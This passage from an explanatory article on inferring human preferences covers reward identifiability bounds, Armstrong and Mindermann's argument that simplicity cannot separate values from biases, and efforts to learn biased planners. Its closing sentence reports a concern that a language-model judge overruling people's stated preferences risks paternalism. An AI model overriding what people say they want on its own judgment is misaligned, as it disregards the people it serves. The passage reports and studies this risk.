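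The bound is less useful when c is small. For a Boltzmann choice between two actions, the curvature is the Fisher information β²q(1 − q) from step three. With β = 1 and gaps of up to 2, the factor 2/c is about 19. With gaps of up to 10, it is about 44,000, because one action becomes very rare. Skalse and Abate object that the bound also requires a unique best-fitting reward, which most sequential problems lack. They also object that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. The first objection matters less for one-step choices, where normalisation makes the reward unique.

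### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who doesn't assume a behavioural model can't infer one along with the reward from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations. They call any rule that turns rewards into behaviour a planner, so a person's planner includes all of their biases. The observer looks for a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy.

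Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. The woman at the counter may like tea best and choose with β = 2, or like it least and choose with β = −2, which favours the options she values less. She could also value nothing and have a planner that produces these habits whatever the reward. Negating the reward and using a planner that negates it back gives the same behaviour in every environment, so none of the tests above can detect the switch.

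The usual response is to prefer the simplest pair, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has three parts:

- Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short program, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
- Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that maximises immediate reward.
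- The pair that people would consider reasonable has to describe both values and biases, and so is probably more complex. Its negation is about equally complex.

They acknowledge that the argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest description, but choosing that language would require already knowing which pair is reasonable. They also consider deriving biases from the limits of a mind that makes the best use of scarce computation. This could favour some planners over others, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

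A more practical reply is to learn the planner from several tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this with demonstrations from similar tasks in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded that learning the planner is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Calibration tasks supply some of that knowledge. If the woman earns points for choosing tea and then chooses it, β = −2 no longer fits, provided she wants the points and plans the same way when she chooses for herself.

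Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone can't establish them. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, since people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share such assumptions. The language-model judge used by Horter and colleagues also relies on normative assumptions when it lowers β for choices that psychologists have classified as biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.
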